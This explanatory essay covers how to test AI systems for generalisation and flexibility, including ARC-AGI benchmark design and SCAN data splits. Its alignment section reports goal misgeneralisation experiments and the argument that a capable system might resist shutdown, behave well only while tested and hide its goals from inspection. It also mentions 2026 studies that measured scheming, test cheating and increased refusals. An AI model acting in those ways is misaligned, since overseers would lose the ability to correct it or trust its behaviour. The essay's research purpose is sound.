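# Testing AI systems for generalisation to new situations and flexibility in completing tasks

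## What generalisation and flexibility mean in a test

Researchers usually measure an AI system with a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score measures skill, meaning performance on a given task, however the system acquired it. Two other abilities matter when people use a system in conditions nobody planned for. Generalisation is performing well on cases that differ from those in the system's training or those its developers prepared it for. Flexibility is finding another way to the same goal when the usual way fails. A system can score high on a benchmark with little of either, so measuring them requires a different test design.

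### Skill and the ability to acquire it

A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using abilities that would also help her learn many other things. Her skill at chess is therefore evidence of broader ability. Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that this inference fails for machines, because developers can produce skill at any fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data.

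One way to make a system good at a task is to build in the knowledge it needs. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with hand-written knowledge and brute-force search, but neither the program nor what its makers learned from it carried over to much beyond similar board games. Another way is to add training data. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Within days of its release to the public, players well below champion level found strategies that beat it reliably. It had also only played a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

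The limiting case is a lookup table, a program that stores every situation it meets together with the right action. In a new situation, it returns the action for the nearest stored one. It can barely generalise, and more data does not make it generalise better, because that depends only on how it measures nearness. Yet if developers can generate unlimited practice for a game, they can fill the table densely enough for the program to play well. Its score would then rise only because the table had grown. Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were much like this table. Even if they were not, a score on a task that developers could prepare for does not show how much of the performance came from preparation.

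### Degrees of generalisation

In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) distinguish three meanings of generalisation: the process of forming a general rule from examples, the rule itself, and the application of the rule to new data. A tester who sees only a system's answers observes the application and has to infer the process and the rule. How much she can infer depends on how much the new data differ from the examples, and Chollet distinguishes four degrees of this difference.

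| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only situations that hold no uncertainty | A noughts-and-crosses program that works through every possible position |
| Local generalisation, or robustness | New cases of a familiar kind, after many examples of that kind | A program that sorts unfamiliar photographs into cats and dogs after training on many labelled ones |
| Broad generalisation, or "flexibility" | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its creators could not foresee | A robot that enters a random kitchen and makes a cup of coffee |
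| Extreme generalisation | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Human beings |

The noughts-and-crosses program shows that a system can perform perfectly without generalising at all. The large step in the table is from local to broad generalisation. A cat-and-dog classifier needs only local generalisation because its photographs are new but of a kind known in advance. A kitchen robot needs broad generalisation because it may face something nobody anticipated, such as a tap that works by foot pedal. Chollet uses "flexibility" to mean the whole of that broad ability. In the narrower sense, flexibility means finding another route to the same goal when the usual one fails, which is one part of the broad ability that a tester can isolate.

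His other distinction concerns whom a task is new to. System-centric generalisation is success in situations that the system itself has not encountered. Developer-aware generalisation is success in situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. The two can differ widely. In the 1960s, for example, Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogy problems of the kind found in intelligence tests. A fresh problem would have been new to the program, but Evans had already worked out how to solve problems of that form and coded the solution, so a good score was mostly evidence of Evans's own ability. For testing, a novel task is therefore one that neither the system nor its developers prepared for, and the same puzzle can be novel for one system but not for another.

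### Intelligence as efficiency

From this Chollet drew a definition: intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Simplified, and leaving out the weights for how much each task matters, the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience) ]

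The terms have exact meanings, which he takes from algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Take the shortest program that performs a task well enough. Prior knowledge is the share of that program that the system's starting state already supplies. Experience is the relevant information that the system gains in training, counted only where it is new to the system, so that noise and mere repetition add nothing. For generalisation difficulty, write H(a | b) for the length of the shortest program that produces a when b is available. Then

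generalisation difficulty = H(solution | training solution, initial system) ÷ H(solution)

where the training solution is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training cases. The ratio is the share of the real solution that still has to come from somewhere else. If the training solution already works on the test cases, the ratio is zero and the task contributes nothing to the score, however skilled the system is at it.

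In an invented example, two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for each, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.4 to reach that skill and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second needs 0.9 and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5, although the two would tie on a leaderboard that ranked systems by skill alone.

Nobody can calculate this formula for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given output. Test designers can still use it as a checklist of three steps: finding out what the system started with, controlling how much practice it gets, and discarding tasks that the training cases already solve. Chollet presented it as one useful definition among many possible ones.

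### What counts as a reasonable inference

Suppose a test item gives the numbers 2, 4, 8 and the task is to find the next one. Doubling gives 16. Adding 2, then 4, then 6 gives 14. Both rules fit the three numbers, and so do infinitely many others. For example, the formula n² − n + 2 + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) gives 2, 4, 8 for n = 1, 2, 3 whatever the value of c, and its fourth term is 14 + 6c, which can be any number. Revealing a fourth number would eliminate most of the rules that fit the first three, but infinitely many would remain.

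The usual tie-breaker is simplicity, but a simpler rule does not always generalise better. Chollet gives the example of three points on a line: −0.75 with the label false, 0.15 with the label true, and −0.1 with the label true. After the first two points, one of the shortest rules that fit is "true if the number is above zero", and it gets the third point wrong. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. If the third label had been false, the short rule would have been right instead. A learner could not have worked out from the first two points which rule to use.

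In general, no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem, so a learner needs assumptions that suit the problems it will meet. Ilievski and colleagues credit people's ability to learn from a handful of examples largely to such assumptions, which come from evolution and experience. An inference is therefore reasonable when it follows from the evidence and from prior knowledge that the tester can fairly expect of the test-taker. The tester has to state what that knowledge is. Otherwise, she cannot tell whether a system that answers 14 failed to find a pattern or reasoned soundly from assumptions she did not share.

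Chollet proposed listing the knowledge a test assumes and keeping it close to what infants seem to have. He relied on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology which holds that people have four kinds of innate expectations: that objects hold together and persist, that agents pursue goals, that small quantities can be compared and added, and that space has a basic geometry. A test that assumes only this knowledge avoids language and even learned symbols such as arrows. His coloured-grid puzzles, the first of the ARC-AGI benchmarks, follow this approach. He conceded that psychologists have not settled the list and that his puzzles may not capture it well.

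### Inferring the task and finding another route

In the number series, the test-taker has to discover what the task is, whereas other tests give a clear goal and an obstacle to overcome. These tests measure different abilities, and a system could do well at one and badly at the other.

A kitchen robot can illustrate both generalisation and flexibility. If it watches someone put away three cups and must then put away the rest, it has to infer the rule from little evidence, since the cups might be arranged by size, colour or owner. If it has clear instructions to make coffee but the kettle doesn't work, it has to find another way to heat the water, perhaps in a pan on the stove.

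Failures mean different things in the two cases. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because they do not assume that models are agents. On their account, a robot that sorts the cups neatly by the wrong principle had the wrong goal, so its failure does not show that it cannot sort them by the right one. This explanation mostly does not apply to the dead kettle, because the instructions specify the goal. But the tester does need evidence that the robot could make coffee while the kettle worked. Otherwise, the tester cannot infer anything about flexibility from its failure. Testers can get that evidence by using environmental novelty, which means changing the surroundings so that a strategy that used to work fails, while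 keeping the goal and the grading the same.

Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues made a similar distinction before Chollet, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. They separate adaptivity (how quickly a system learns a new task, and how much new knowledge it needs) from robustness (how well it performs under noise, distraction or the failure of its own parts). Robustness in this sense is broader than flexibility, since a system can keep performing well with a noisy sensor without changing its approach. They also warn that a sudden drop to zero in performance doesn't show whether the system broke down or sensibly stopped and called for a human.

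### Two objections

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluations should measure generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as how broadly and reliably a system performs, and formalise it as the system's expected score over a distribution of tasks. They add a curve showing how success falls as tasks get harder, because two systems with the same average may differ greatly if one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They state that this is not generalisation in the learning theorist's sense. They also see no use in positing a hidden capacity, since overlap between tasks could explain why systems that do well on some do well on others.

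Their illustration has three engineers building robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises for all three sports and succeeds. The second optimises for handball and badminton and fails at polo. The third looks for a single underlying "athletic intelligence" and finds that no such thing fits the sports' conflicting demands. But the successful engineer knew about all three sports from the start, and the example doesn't include a fourth, which would be the informative test. Chollet had already objected that when developers know the tasks in a multi-task benchmark, they can prepare for each one, so a longer list only means more preparation. He can also reject the charge about hidden capacities, because he treats an ability as a construct that testers build from results and theory, not as an object inside the machine.

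The objection still holds for a company that needs forty known tasks done and has a system that does them. The company has no reason to care how the system acquired the skill, and Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when the task as specified is all anyone wants. Dhar and colleagues want evaluators to add new tasks as they emerge. If developers have not prepared for those tasks, the two proposals are similar, and the remaining dispute is whether to count what the system needed to get its score, which is the denominator of the formula. Counting this hardly matters for tasks already in the sample, but it seems to matter a great deal for tasks nobody has thought of yet, because no one will have prepared the system for them.

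Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that if researchers apply a definition through one class of abstract puzzle, they may end up measuring aptitude for that class. Defenders answer that the puzzles are deliberately diverse and easy for people, so a system that fails them has a real gap. Aguilera Briones finds this answer reasonable, and it does hold for failures, but it gives much less support for treating success as evidence of general ability. In the 1970s the psychologist Allen Newell expected a machine to need planning, learning and several kinds of reasoning to play chess well, because people do, but a machine later won without most of them. Chollet cited that precedent as a warning about his own puzzles, and he listed among their weaknesses that nobody had established what a high score predicts.

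His better reply is that the definition requires a range of tasks but does not specify puzzles. He sketched one alternative in which developers train a system on one game, and an arbiter then measures how much practice it needs to reach a set level at related games the developers did not know about, such as League of Legends after Dota 2. The objection then applies to the evidence and becomes a question of what Harding and Sharadin discuss as construct validity, whether a test resembles the ability it is meant to measure. In their example, spotting forged Yuan dynasty vases demonstrates an ability to spot forged Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. If unfamiliar games and grid puzzles ranked systems in the same order, puzzle aptitude would be a poor explanation of the scores. Dhar and colleagues report that scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles correlate only loosely with people's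 preferences between chatbots. This is some evidence against a broad reading of those scores, though people's preferences do not measure how efficiently a system learns either.

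## Why these tests matter if steering lags behind capability

Developers can check a system's behaviour only in situations they have thought of. Gaps in these checks do limited harm if the system is helpless in other situations, but if it stays competent, the harm depends largely on whether it still pursues the goals and respects the limits that its developers and users intend. Getting a system to do this is called steering, and researchers usually call success at it alignment. Some of them expect competence to carry over to new situations further than alignment does. If they are right, a test of generalisation also provides some evidence about risk.

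### The argument in steps

1. A system becomes competent in situations unlike those in its training.
2. Its training shaped its aims only in familiar situations, and its developers checked its behaviour only there.
3. More than one aim fits good behaviour in the familiar situations.
4. Therefore, in an unfamiliar situation, the system may competently pursue an aim that nobody intended.

The conclusion does not follow without the third premise, which is easy to overlook. Just as more than one rule fits the number series 2, 4, 8, more than one aim can fit the same behaviour in training. Suppose a delivery robot trains in office buildings where reception is always beside the main entrance. "Take the parcel to reception" and "take the parcel to the entrance" produce the same deliveries there, so rewarding correct deliveries cannot favour one aim over the other. In a building with reception on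 the fourth floor, a robot with the second aim will navigate unfamiliar corridors successfully but leave the parcel at the entrance instead of reception.

Saying that a robot has a goal need not imply that it wants anything. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a description of behaviour. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal in a given setting if the system performs the corresponding task well there. On the paper's definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when three conditions hold in a new setting. First, the system is capable of the intended task, meaning that a little tuning would make it perform the task well. Second, its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal. Third, its behaviour is consistent with some other goal, which rules out systems that merely break down.

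A test of generalisation provides evidence about the first premise. Suppose a company has checked how its assistant behaves in office software, and the assistant then works out an unfamiliar game within a few moves. The company now knows that the assistant can act effectively in situations the checks didn't cover, but not what it will try to do in them.

### Agents that kept their skill and missed the target

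*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The paper's best-known agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward. During training the layout of the levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

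To find out what it had learned instead, they made the end wall permeable. The agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, so "go right" describes its aim better than "go to the wall". In another experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in mazes had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). The training hadn't settled whether the goal was the colour or the shape, so nobody can call that choice wrong without first deciding which one mattered.

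Langosco and colleagues also gave a formal way to tell a wrong aim from a breakdown. Write τ for the path an agent takes. Then p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path averaged over agents that each pursue some reward, and p_dev(τ) is its probability averaged over mechanisms that pursue none. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward in the test is low and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Researchers tested this calculation on a small grid of squares. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading straight to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that got stuck after they moved the starting square. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so researchers mostly have to judge by watching the system.

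A raw score can hide the failure. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later run of the experiment, in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. That score may not reflect any skill at finding coins. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of the levels, and an agent that ignores coins will still hit some of them by accident. The trained agent's 3.63-point lead may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

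Shah and colleagues found similar failures in other kinds of system. One agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe its own penalties. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and was penalised much less. They also gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with two unknowns that the model had to ask about. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

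The known remedy is more varied training. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. But developers have to know which feature to vary, and some features never change during training because nobody thinks of them as features. Shah and colleagues give the absence of a pandemic as an example.

These experiments are several years old and used systems much weaker than current ones. Researchers also designed most of the tests to produce the failure, which is why Shah and colleagues say their examples provide little evidence about how likely it is. The experiments did show that a system trained with a correct reward can still learn an unintended aim. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still uses CoinRun to make that point and to distinguish the problem from goal misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing.

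### Soares's prediction and the analogy with evolution

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicts that some system will eventually generalise far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, but that its alignment will not generalise with it. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

Soares's reason is that many different training tasks share the same simple logic, so they teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He compares good capabilities to an "attractor well", a hollow that a learner tends to slide into from many starting points. But effective thinking serves almost any objective, so learning it doesn't determine which objective a system has, and nothing similar pulls the system towards what the developers want. He adds that competence works against restraints,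 because a system with almost any objective has a reason to avoid being shut down. If it picked up a habit of accepting shutdown in training, that habit may give way once it can reason about shutdown.

His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, and it produced creatures that enjoyed food and sex, which worked well for spreading genes at the time. When people became able to understand genetics, they still did not eat for the sake of their genes, and they invented contraception.

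*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) reviews the dispute that followed. In Byrnes's version of Soares's case, open-ended progress requires generating ideas, selecting the ones that work, and building on those. A learner that does all three keeps putting itself in new situations, as people did when they invented ice cream and video games. It stays competent in these situations because experiments and failed plans expose false beliefs in any field. Its aims may not stay good, because there is no comparable process for exposing bad ones.

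Byrnes nevertheless thinks evolution is a poor analogy for training an AI system. He compares training to what a person learns within a lifetime, and evolution to, at most, an automated search over a few settings of the training code. He instead imagines a designer called Ev, who built human beings 100,000 years ago. She gave them drives such as a taste for sugar, tested them in the Africa of the time, and came back today to a world of fizzy drinks and virtual friends that she had not foreseen. The story raises the same worry without relying on natural selection. The worry is weaker for AI, though, because developers can supervise their systems, whereas Ev was away for 100,000 years. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace doubt that there was much of a failure to explain, since people still have children and the species has not died out.

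Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope argue, against Soares, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to bring it about. Byrnes gives the example that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. A system that had learned human preferences could apply them to things nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes replies that this assumes the preferences govern the system and will keep governing it as its ideas and options change. He leans towards pessimism but says he is unsure.

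Soares's reason seems to support less than he concludes from it. It explains why competence should spread without much help from developers, but it does not show that aims must go astray, because developers do correct aims, at least where they look. How far those corrections reach is an empirical question, but Soares and Byrnes both limit what can be learned about it from current systems. Soares stated in advance that good answers to moral questions would not count against his view, and he admits that most of the early warning he expects has already arrived. Byrnes judged that the models available when he wrote did not yet combine his three ingredients to any significant degree. Experiments on existing models can show how well good behaviour carries over the distances tested, but they may not settle what a far more autonomous system would do.

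### Two attempts to make good behaviour carry over

OpenAI published two such experiments in 2026, and their results support different conclusions. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March, Korbak, Raymond and colleagues trained a model on invented stories, articles and lectures about AIs that faced a temptation and either resisted or gave in. They did this during midtraining, an extra stage between a language model's initial training on huge amounts of text and its later reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, published in June, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model when its own conduct in realistic conversations showed traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks.

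| | Midtraining on stories about AIs | Reinforcement learning on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One the size of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025 | An OpenAI model that the paper does not name |
| Added training | 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens, or word fragments), with either good or bad AI behaviour | Conversations covering 15 traits in 12 fields, as 5% of the reinforcement learning data |
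| Comparison | The same model without the documents | The same model with equal computing power and only standard data |
| Tests close to the training | A clear difference in the expected order | Average trait score rose from 0.406 to 0.607 |
| Tests further away | Seven chat tests: no consistent difference between good and bad stories. Agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks: no significant difference on average between the three versions | Better on 44 of 53 tests and 9.1 percentage points higher on average, with 30 gains and 3 losses statistically significant |

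The midtraining had its clearest effect on multiple-choice questions about fictional AIs, which closely resembled the documents. Even on these questions, the gap between good and bad stories was smaller than the roughly 15 points that Tice and colleagues, who made the documents, had found with their own models. On the chat tests, the model behaved at least as well after either kind of story as it did without any. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI suggest that training on text about alignment may have mattered more than what the AIs in the stories chose. The later reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions affected distant tests more than the stories did.

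Earlier experiments had shown that training a model to write insecure code could make it deceptive and harmful in unrelated settings, so Jagadeesh and colleagues wanted to know whether good conduct spreads in the same way. In their most demanding version, the added conversations were all about health, but the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by 11.3 points on average. One of these tests used impossible programming problems, which a model can pass only by cheating, and the model's score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The gains seem to have come from the reward, because the same mixed-field conversations with a reward for general helpfulness produced no significant gain on any of ten representative tests.

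Some of the headline gain reflects caution, as the trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, against 13.2% for the comparison model. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases in which neither model refused, the mean gain over 20 tests was 11.0 points. But seven of those tests measured the trained traits themselves. Without them, the mean gain was about 6 points, and the gain was close to zero on two highly relevant tests: 0.2 points for scheming (covert rule-breaking or deliberate underperformance) and −0.3 points for deception in the model's written reasoning. On the 16 tests that used data from real use, the average gain was 3.6 points with refusals included. The transfer looks real, but it is smaller and less consistent than the average over all 53 tests suggests.

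Together, these studies count against any simple claim that alignment always or never generalises, since the outcome seems to depend on how developers instil it. But the studies differ in many ways, including the stage of training, the amount and kind of data, and probably the model, so they do not show that rewarding conduct works and telling stories does not. The midtraining study also had only one run for each condition.

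Neither study tests whether competence generalises further than alignment. Testing that would require increasingly unfamiliar tasks, with separate scores for how well the system performs and whether it keeps to the intended goal and limits. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that the trained model scored 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions, but a fixed set of questions does not show how far competence generalises.

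### Whether a high score calls for more caution

According to the step-by-step argument, the risk comes from the gap between what a system can do and what people have checked. A higher generalisation score therefore increases the risk, and calls for more caution, only if the checking does not keep up.

Better generalisation can also shorten that distance. A language model has to infer what the user wants from the little evidence in its instructions and examples. Gopher was instructed to give the value once all the variables were known, so a model better at combining that instruction with the ten examples would probably have answered 8 straight away. A reader commenting on Byrnes's review argued more broadly that language models have absorbed a far more detailed account of human wishes than Ev's crude drives provide, and that they can often infer what someone meant by a badly written request.

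An AI system can understand an intention without acting on it. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the pandemic to book restaurant tables for a user called Alice. Once the pandemic starts, it may know that she would rather meet her friends by video call and still persuade her to go out. The agents that overstepped their limits in 2026 could have lacked either understanding or motivation, and the two problems need different fixes.

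*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates capability from steering using the example of a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what its actions will lead to and one that rates the results. Better predictions lead to fewer blunders, but they also make the system more effective at bringing about the wrong results if the ratings are biased. Its generalisation score could rise with either outcome.

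A low score does not make a system safe either. Langosco and colleagues say that failures of competence risk only accidents, but an accident in a hospital or on a road can kill someone. A system also has to generalise the limits it is given. If an operator tells it never to delete customer records, it needs to recognise that overwriting the database would have the same effect, and a system that generalises badly may break the rule without having any wrong aim. A low score is therefore a reason to keep a system to familiar work, and a high score is a reason to check its behaviour more widely before a company decides whether to release it or anyone relies on it.

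A tester cannot tell from a capability test alone which goal an agent has learned. Two equally skilled CoinRun agents, one that learned to get the coin and one that learned to go right, will get the same scores on levels with the coin at the far end, however new those levels are. To distinguish them, the tester needs a level where the two goals lead to different places. If an agent misses the coin there, she also has to watch how it handles the obstacles to see whether it had the wrong goal or lacked the skill.

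Shah and colleagues describe a case in which testing fails. A capable system with an unintended goal might realise that people will shut it down if it behaves badly, and so behave during testing exactly as a well-steered system would. More tests of the same kind would not expose it, so they propose examining the computation inside the model as well as its outputs. They warn, however, that training against such an examination could produce a system that hides its goal from the examination too.

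## Making tasks that the system has not met before

A score shows generalisation only if the tasks were new to the system. Testers can rarely inspect what a system was trained on, so they have to build and protect the tasks in ways that make novelty likely. Chollet's coloured-grid benchmark has had three versions since 2019, and its makers have published their reasons for each change, including faults they found in their own work. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit Chollet co-founded, now runs all three.

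### Which knowledge the tasks may assume

ARC-AGI-1, the original version, assumes only Core Knowledge, and its public training tasks show test-takers everything they will need from it. Each task consists of a few pairs of grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns an input grid into an output grid, and the test-taker has to produce the output for a new input. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, describe a task with two example pairs, which a person might solve like this:

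1. She looks at the first pair. The input contains straight red lines, and the output has light-blue diamonds around them.
2. She looks for a rule that would produce the diamonds. Each one is symmetrical about its red line, so the line seems to act as a mirror axis.
3. She checks the rule against the second pair, including how large each diamond should be.
4. She applies the rule to the new input, where the lines lie elsewhere, and fills in every cell of the output.

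The test-taker has two attempts, and a single wrong cell makes an answer wrong. The grids have at most 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. A person sees coloured squares, but a language model usually receives rows of numbers in which each number stands for a colour.

Even this task requires treating a row of red cells as one object. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) criticises the puzzles on this point, because recognising an object can depend on context, which makes the required core knowledge "enormously open-ended". A system may therefore fail because it divides up the grid differently from a person, even if it is good at inferring rules.

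*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) sets stricter rules about cultural knowledge. The benchmark's tasks are small video games that rely only on Core Knowledge, which here includes simple physics such as gravity and bouncing. The games may not use numbers, letters, recognisable pictures such as flowers or keys, or conventions such as green meaning "go". Each game's public name is a four-character code because a descriptive name could reveal what the player has to do.

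### Making tasks differ from known ones and from each other

Every ARC-AGI-1 task has its own rule, but not all the tasks were good tests. In the first competition, in 2020, the best entry solved 20% of the 100 private tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of these tasks were solved by at least one entry, mostly through brute-force search. The programs tried huge numbers of combinations of ready-made operations until one fitted the examples. Many of the rules were new but simple enough for a program to find without much understanding.

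ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grid format but combined several rules in a task. In one task, the test-taker has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole of the same shape. In another, a colour determines whether shapes stack on the left or the right. Some tasks define their own symbols. For example, coloured rectangles with holes show which colour to give to other shapes with the same number of holes. Reviewers also compared the tasks with each other and removed overlaps where one program would probably solve two of them.

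ARC-AGI-3 replaced the example pairs with interaction. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer what counts as winning and then plan how to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

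The Foundation set up a small game studio to make these games. Each game needs several mechanics, because making one mechanic larger or harder would mostly test the same idea again. Each game also needs at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

The studio's designers had to avoid resemblance both to existing video games and to each other's work. As a practical check, they asked whether one program could solve two games and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put together. For games A and B, they treated the pair as probably too similar if

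length(shared program) ≤ ½ × [length(program for A) + length(program for B)]

If each separate solution is 500 lines long, the shared program must be no longer than 500 lines to meet this condition. But a program that solves both games also solves each one alone, so it can rarely be that short unless the games are almost the same. The check catches near-copies, but two games could share much of their logic and still pass.

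Another rule is that random play must have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a level. Introductory levels may exceed this limit, and in one public game the probability for the first level is exactly 1 in 355. To check a level, the studio's software makes random moves and builds a map of the game, with a point for every state and an arrow for every action that leads from one state to another. From the map it can calculate the probability, or at least put a bound on it. The limit matters because the top two entries in a 2025 preview competition played in a similar way, exploring as many actions as they could to find a winning combination.

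### Why withheld tasks should differ in structure

A common way to test a learning system is to shuffle a collection of examples, train it on most of them and test it on the rest. The test examples are new, but they come from the same mixture as the training examples, so the system can often succeed by recombining pieces it saw in training.

Lake and Baroni (2017) showed how much the choice of split between training and test data matters in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They created SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands such as "jump twice" and "walk around left", and trained small neural networks to translate each command into a sequence of actions. Across experiments, they withheld different parts of this set from training.

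| Commands withheld for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on those that need up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Every combination containing "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| Every combination containing "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

In the random split, a test command such as "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" was new only as a whole. Each half of it had appeared in 83 training commands. Training on just 4% of the commands was enough for about 93% accuracy. When Lake and Baroni instead withheld commands from training according to their structure, networks that had done well on the random split mostly failed. One network design scored 99.7% on the random split and 0.08% on the "jump" split.

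The "turn left" result shows that a structural split can also test less generalisation than it seems to. The networks never trained on commands that combined "turn left" with other words, but they had practised turning left in commands such as "walk left". Jumping, by contrast, appeared only in the bare command "jump". A tester therefore has to check that other training examples don't include what she meant to withhold.

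Lake and Baroni suspected that people would find it easy to treat "jump" like "walk", but conceded that the networks may have lacked evidence that the two words were of the same sort. They therefore added some combinations containing "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3% with eight examples and 88.4% with 32. So the networks could learn the pattern, but only from many more examples than the rule required.

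*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that a follow-up study, which rearranged only familiar words, found considerably more evidence of systematic behaviour but still concluded that the networks did not learn the rules for combining words. These networks were small and predate large language models, so their scores are no guide to current systems, but the lesson about test design does not depend on those scores.

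### What to publish and what to withhold

The ARC-AGI benchmarks have two kinds of unpublished task sets. Private sets are for competitions in which the organisers run the entries themselves. Semi-private sets are for testing commercial models, which means sending the tasks to a company's servers and accepting some risk of a leak.

| Version | Public tasks | Withheld tasks | Evidence that people can solve them |
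|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 for training, 400 for evaluation | 100 private, with 100 semi-private added in 2024 | Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private set |
| ARC-AGI-2 | A training set and 120 tasks for evaluation | 120 private, 120 semi-private | At least two people solved each task, out of two to ten who tried it |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 games | 55 private, 55 semi-private | At least two of ten people completed each game |

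For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues matched the public and private sets so closely that people's average accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them. A public score is therefore a good guide to a private one, but preparing on the public tasks is also likely to help with the private ones. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation instead used 25 public games to demonstrate the format and withheld harder games whose mechanics overlap little with the public ones.

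This arrangement is closer to the "jump" split than to the random one, but it has two drawbacks. The withheld games are harder as well as less familiar, so it is unclear how much of a system's drop in score on them comes from novelty. Outside researchers also cannot easily check the results. *Schema* (2026), which tests a method for exploring unknown games, uses the 25 public ones because the organisers don't release the others for general academic use. Yet the Foundation says scores on the public games are not a valid measure of progress.

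### Showing that people can solve the tasks

If nobody can solve a puzzle, a system's failure at it doesn't show what the system lacks. The Foundation therefore had ten members of the public try each game at a test centre in San Francisco, without instructions. A game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played it, and many games had six or more successes. Altogether, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.

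The Foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. A game that only one person in ten can complete would still have about a 26% chance of being solved by at least two of ten players. In the ARC-AGI-2 sessions, which included tasks that the researchers later dropped, people solved 62% of the puzzles they attempted.

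Human testing can show that a task is possible even if the bar for success is low. It can also reveal whether a task depends on special knowledge. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between people's performance on ARC-AGI-2 and their jobs or experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles. This supports the claim that the tasks need little special training, but it does not show that they need only what infants know. The adults tested on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 had years of ordinary experience to draw on, which for ARC-AGI-3 may well include playing video games.

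### How tasks stop being novel

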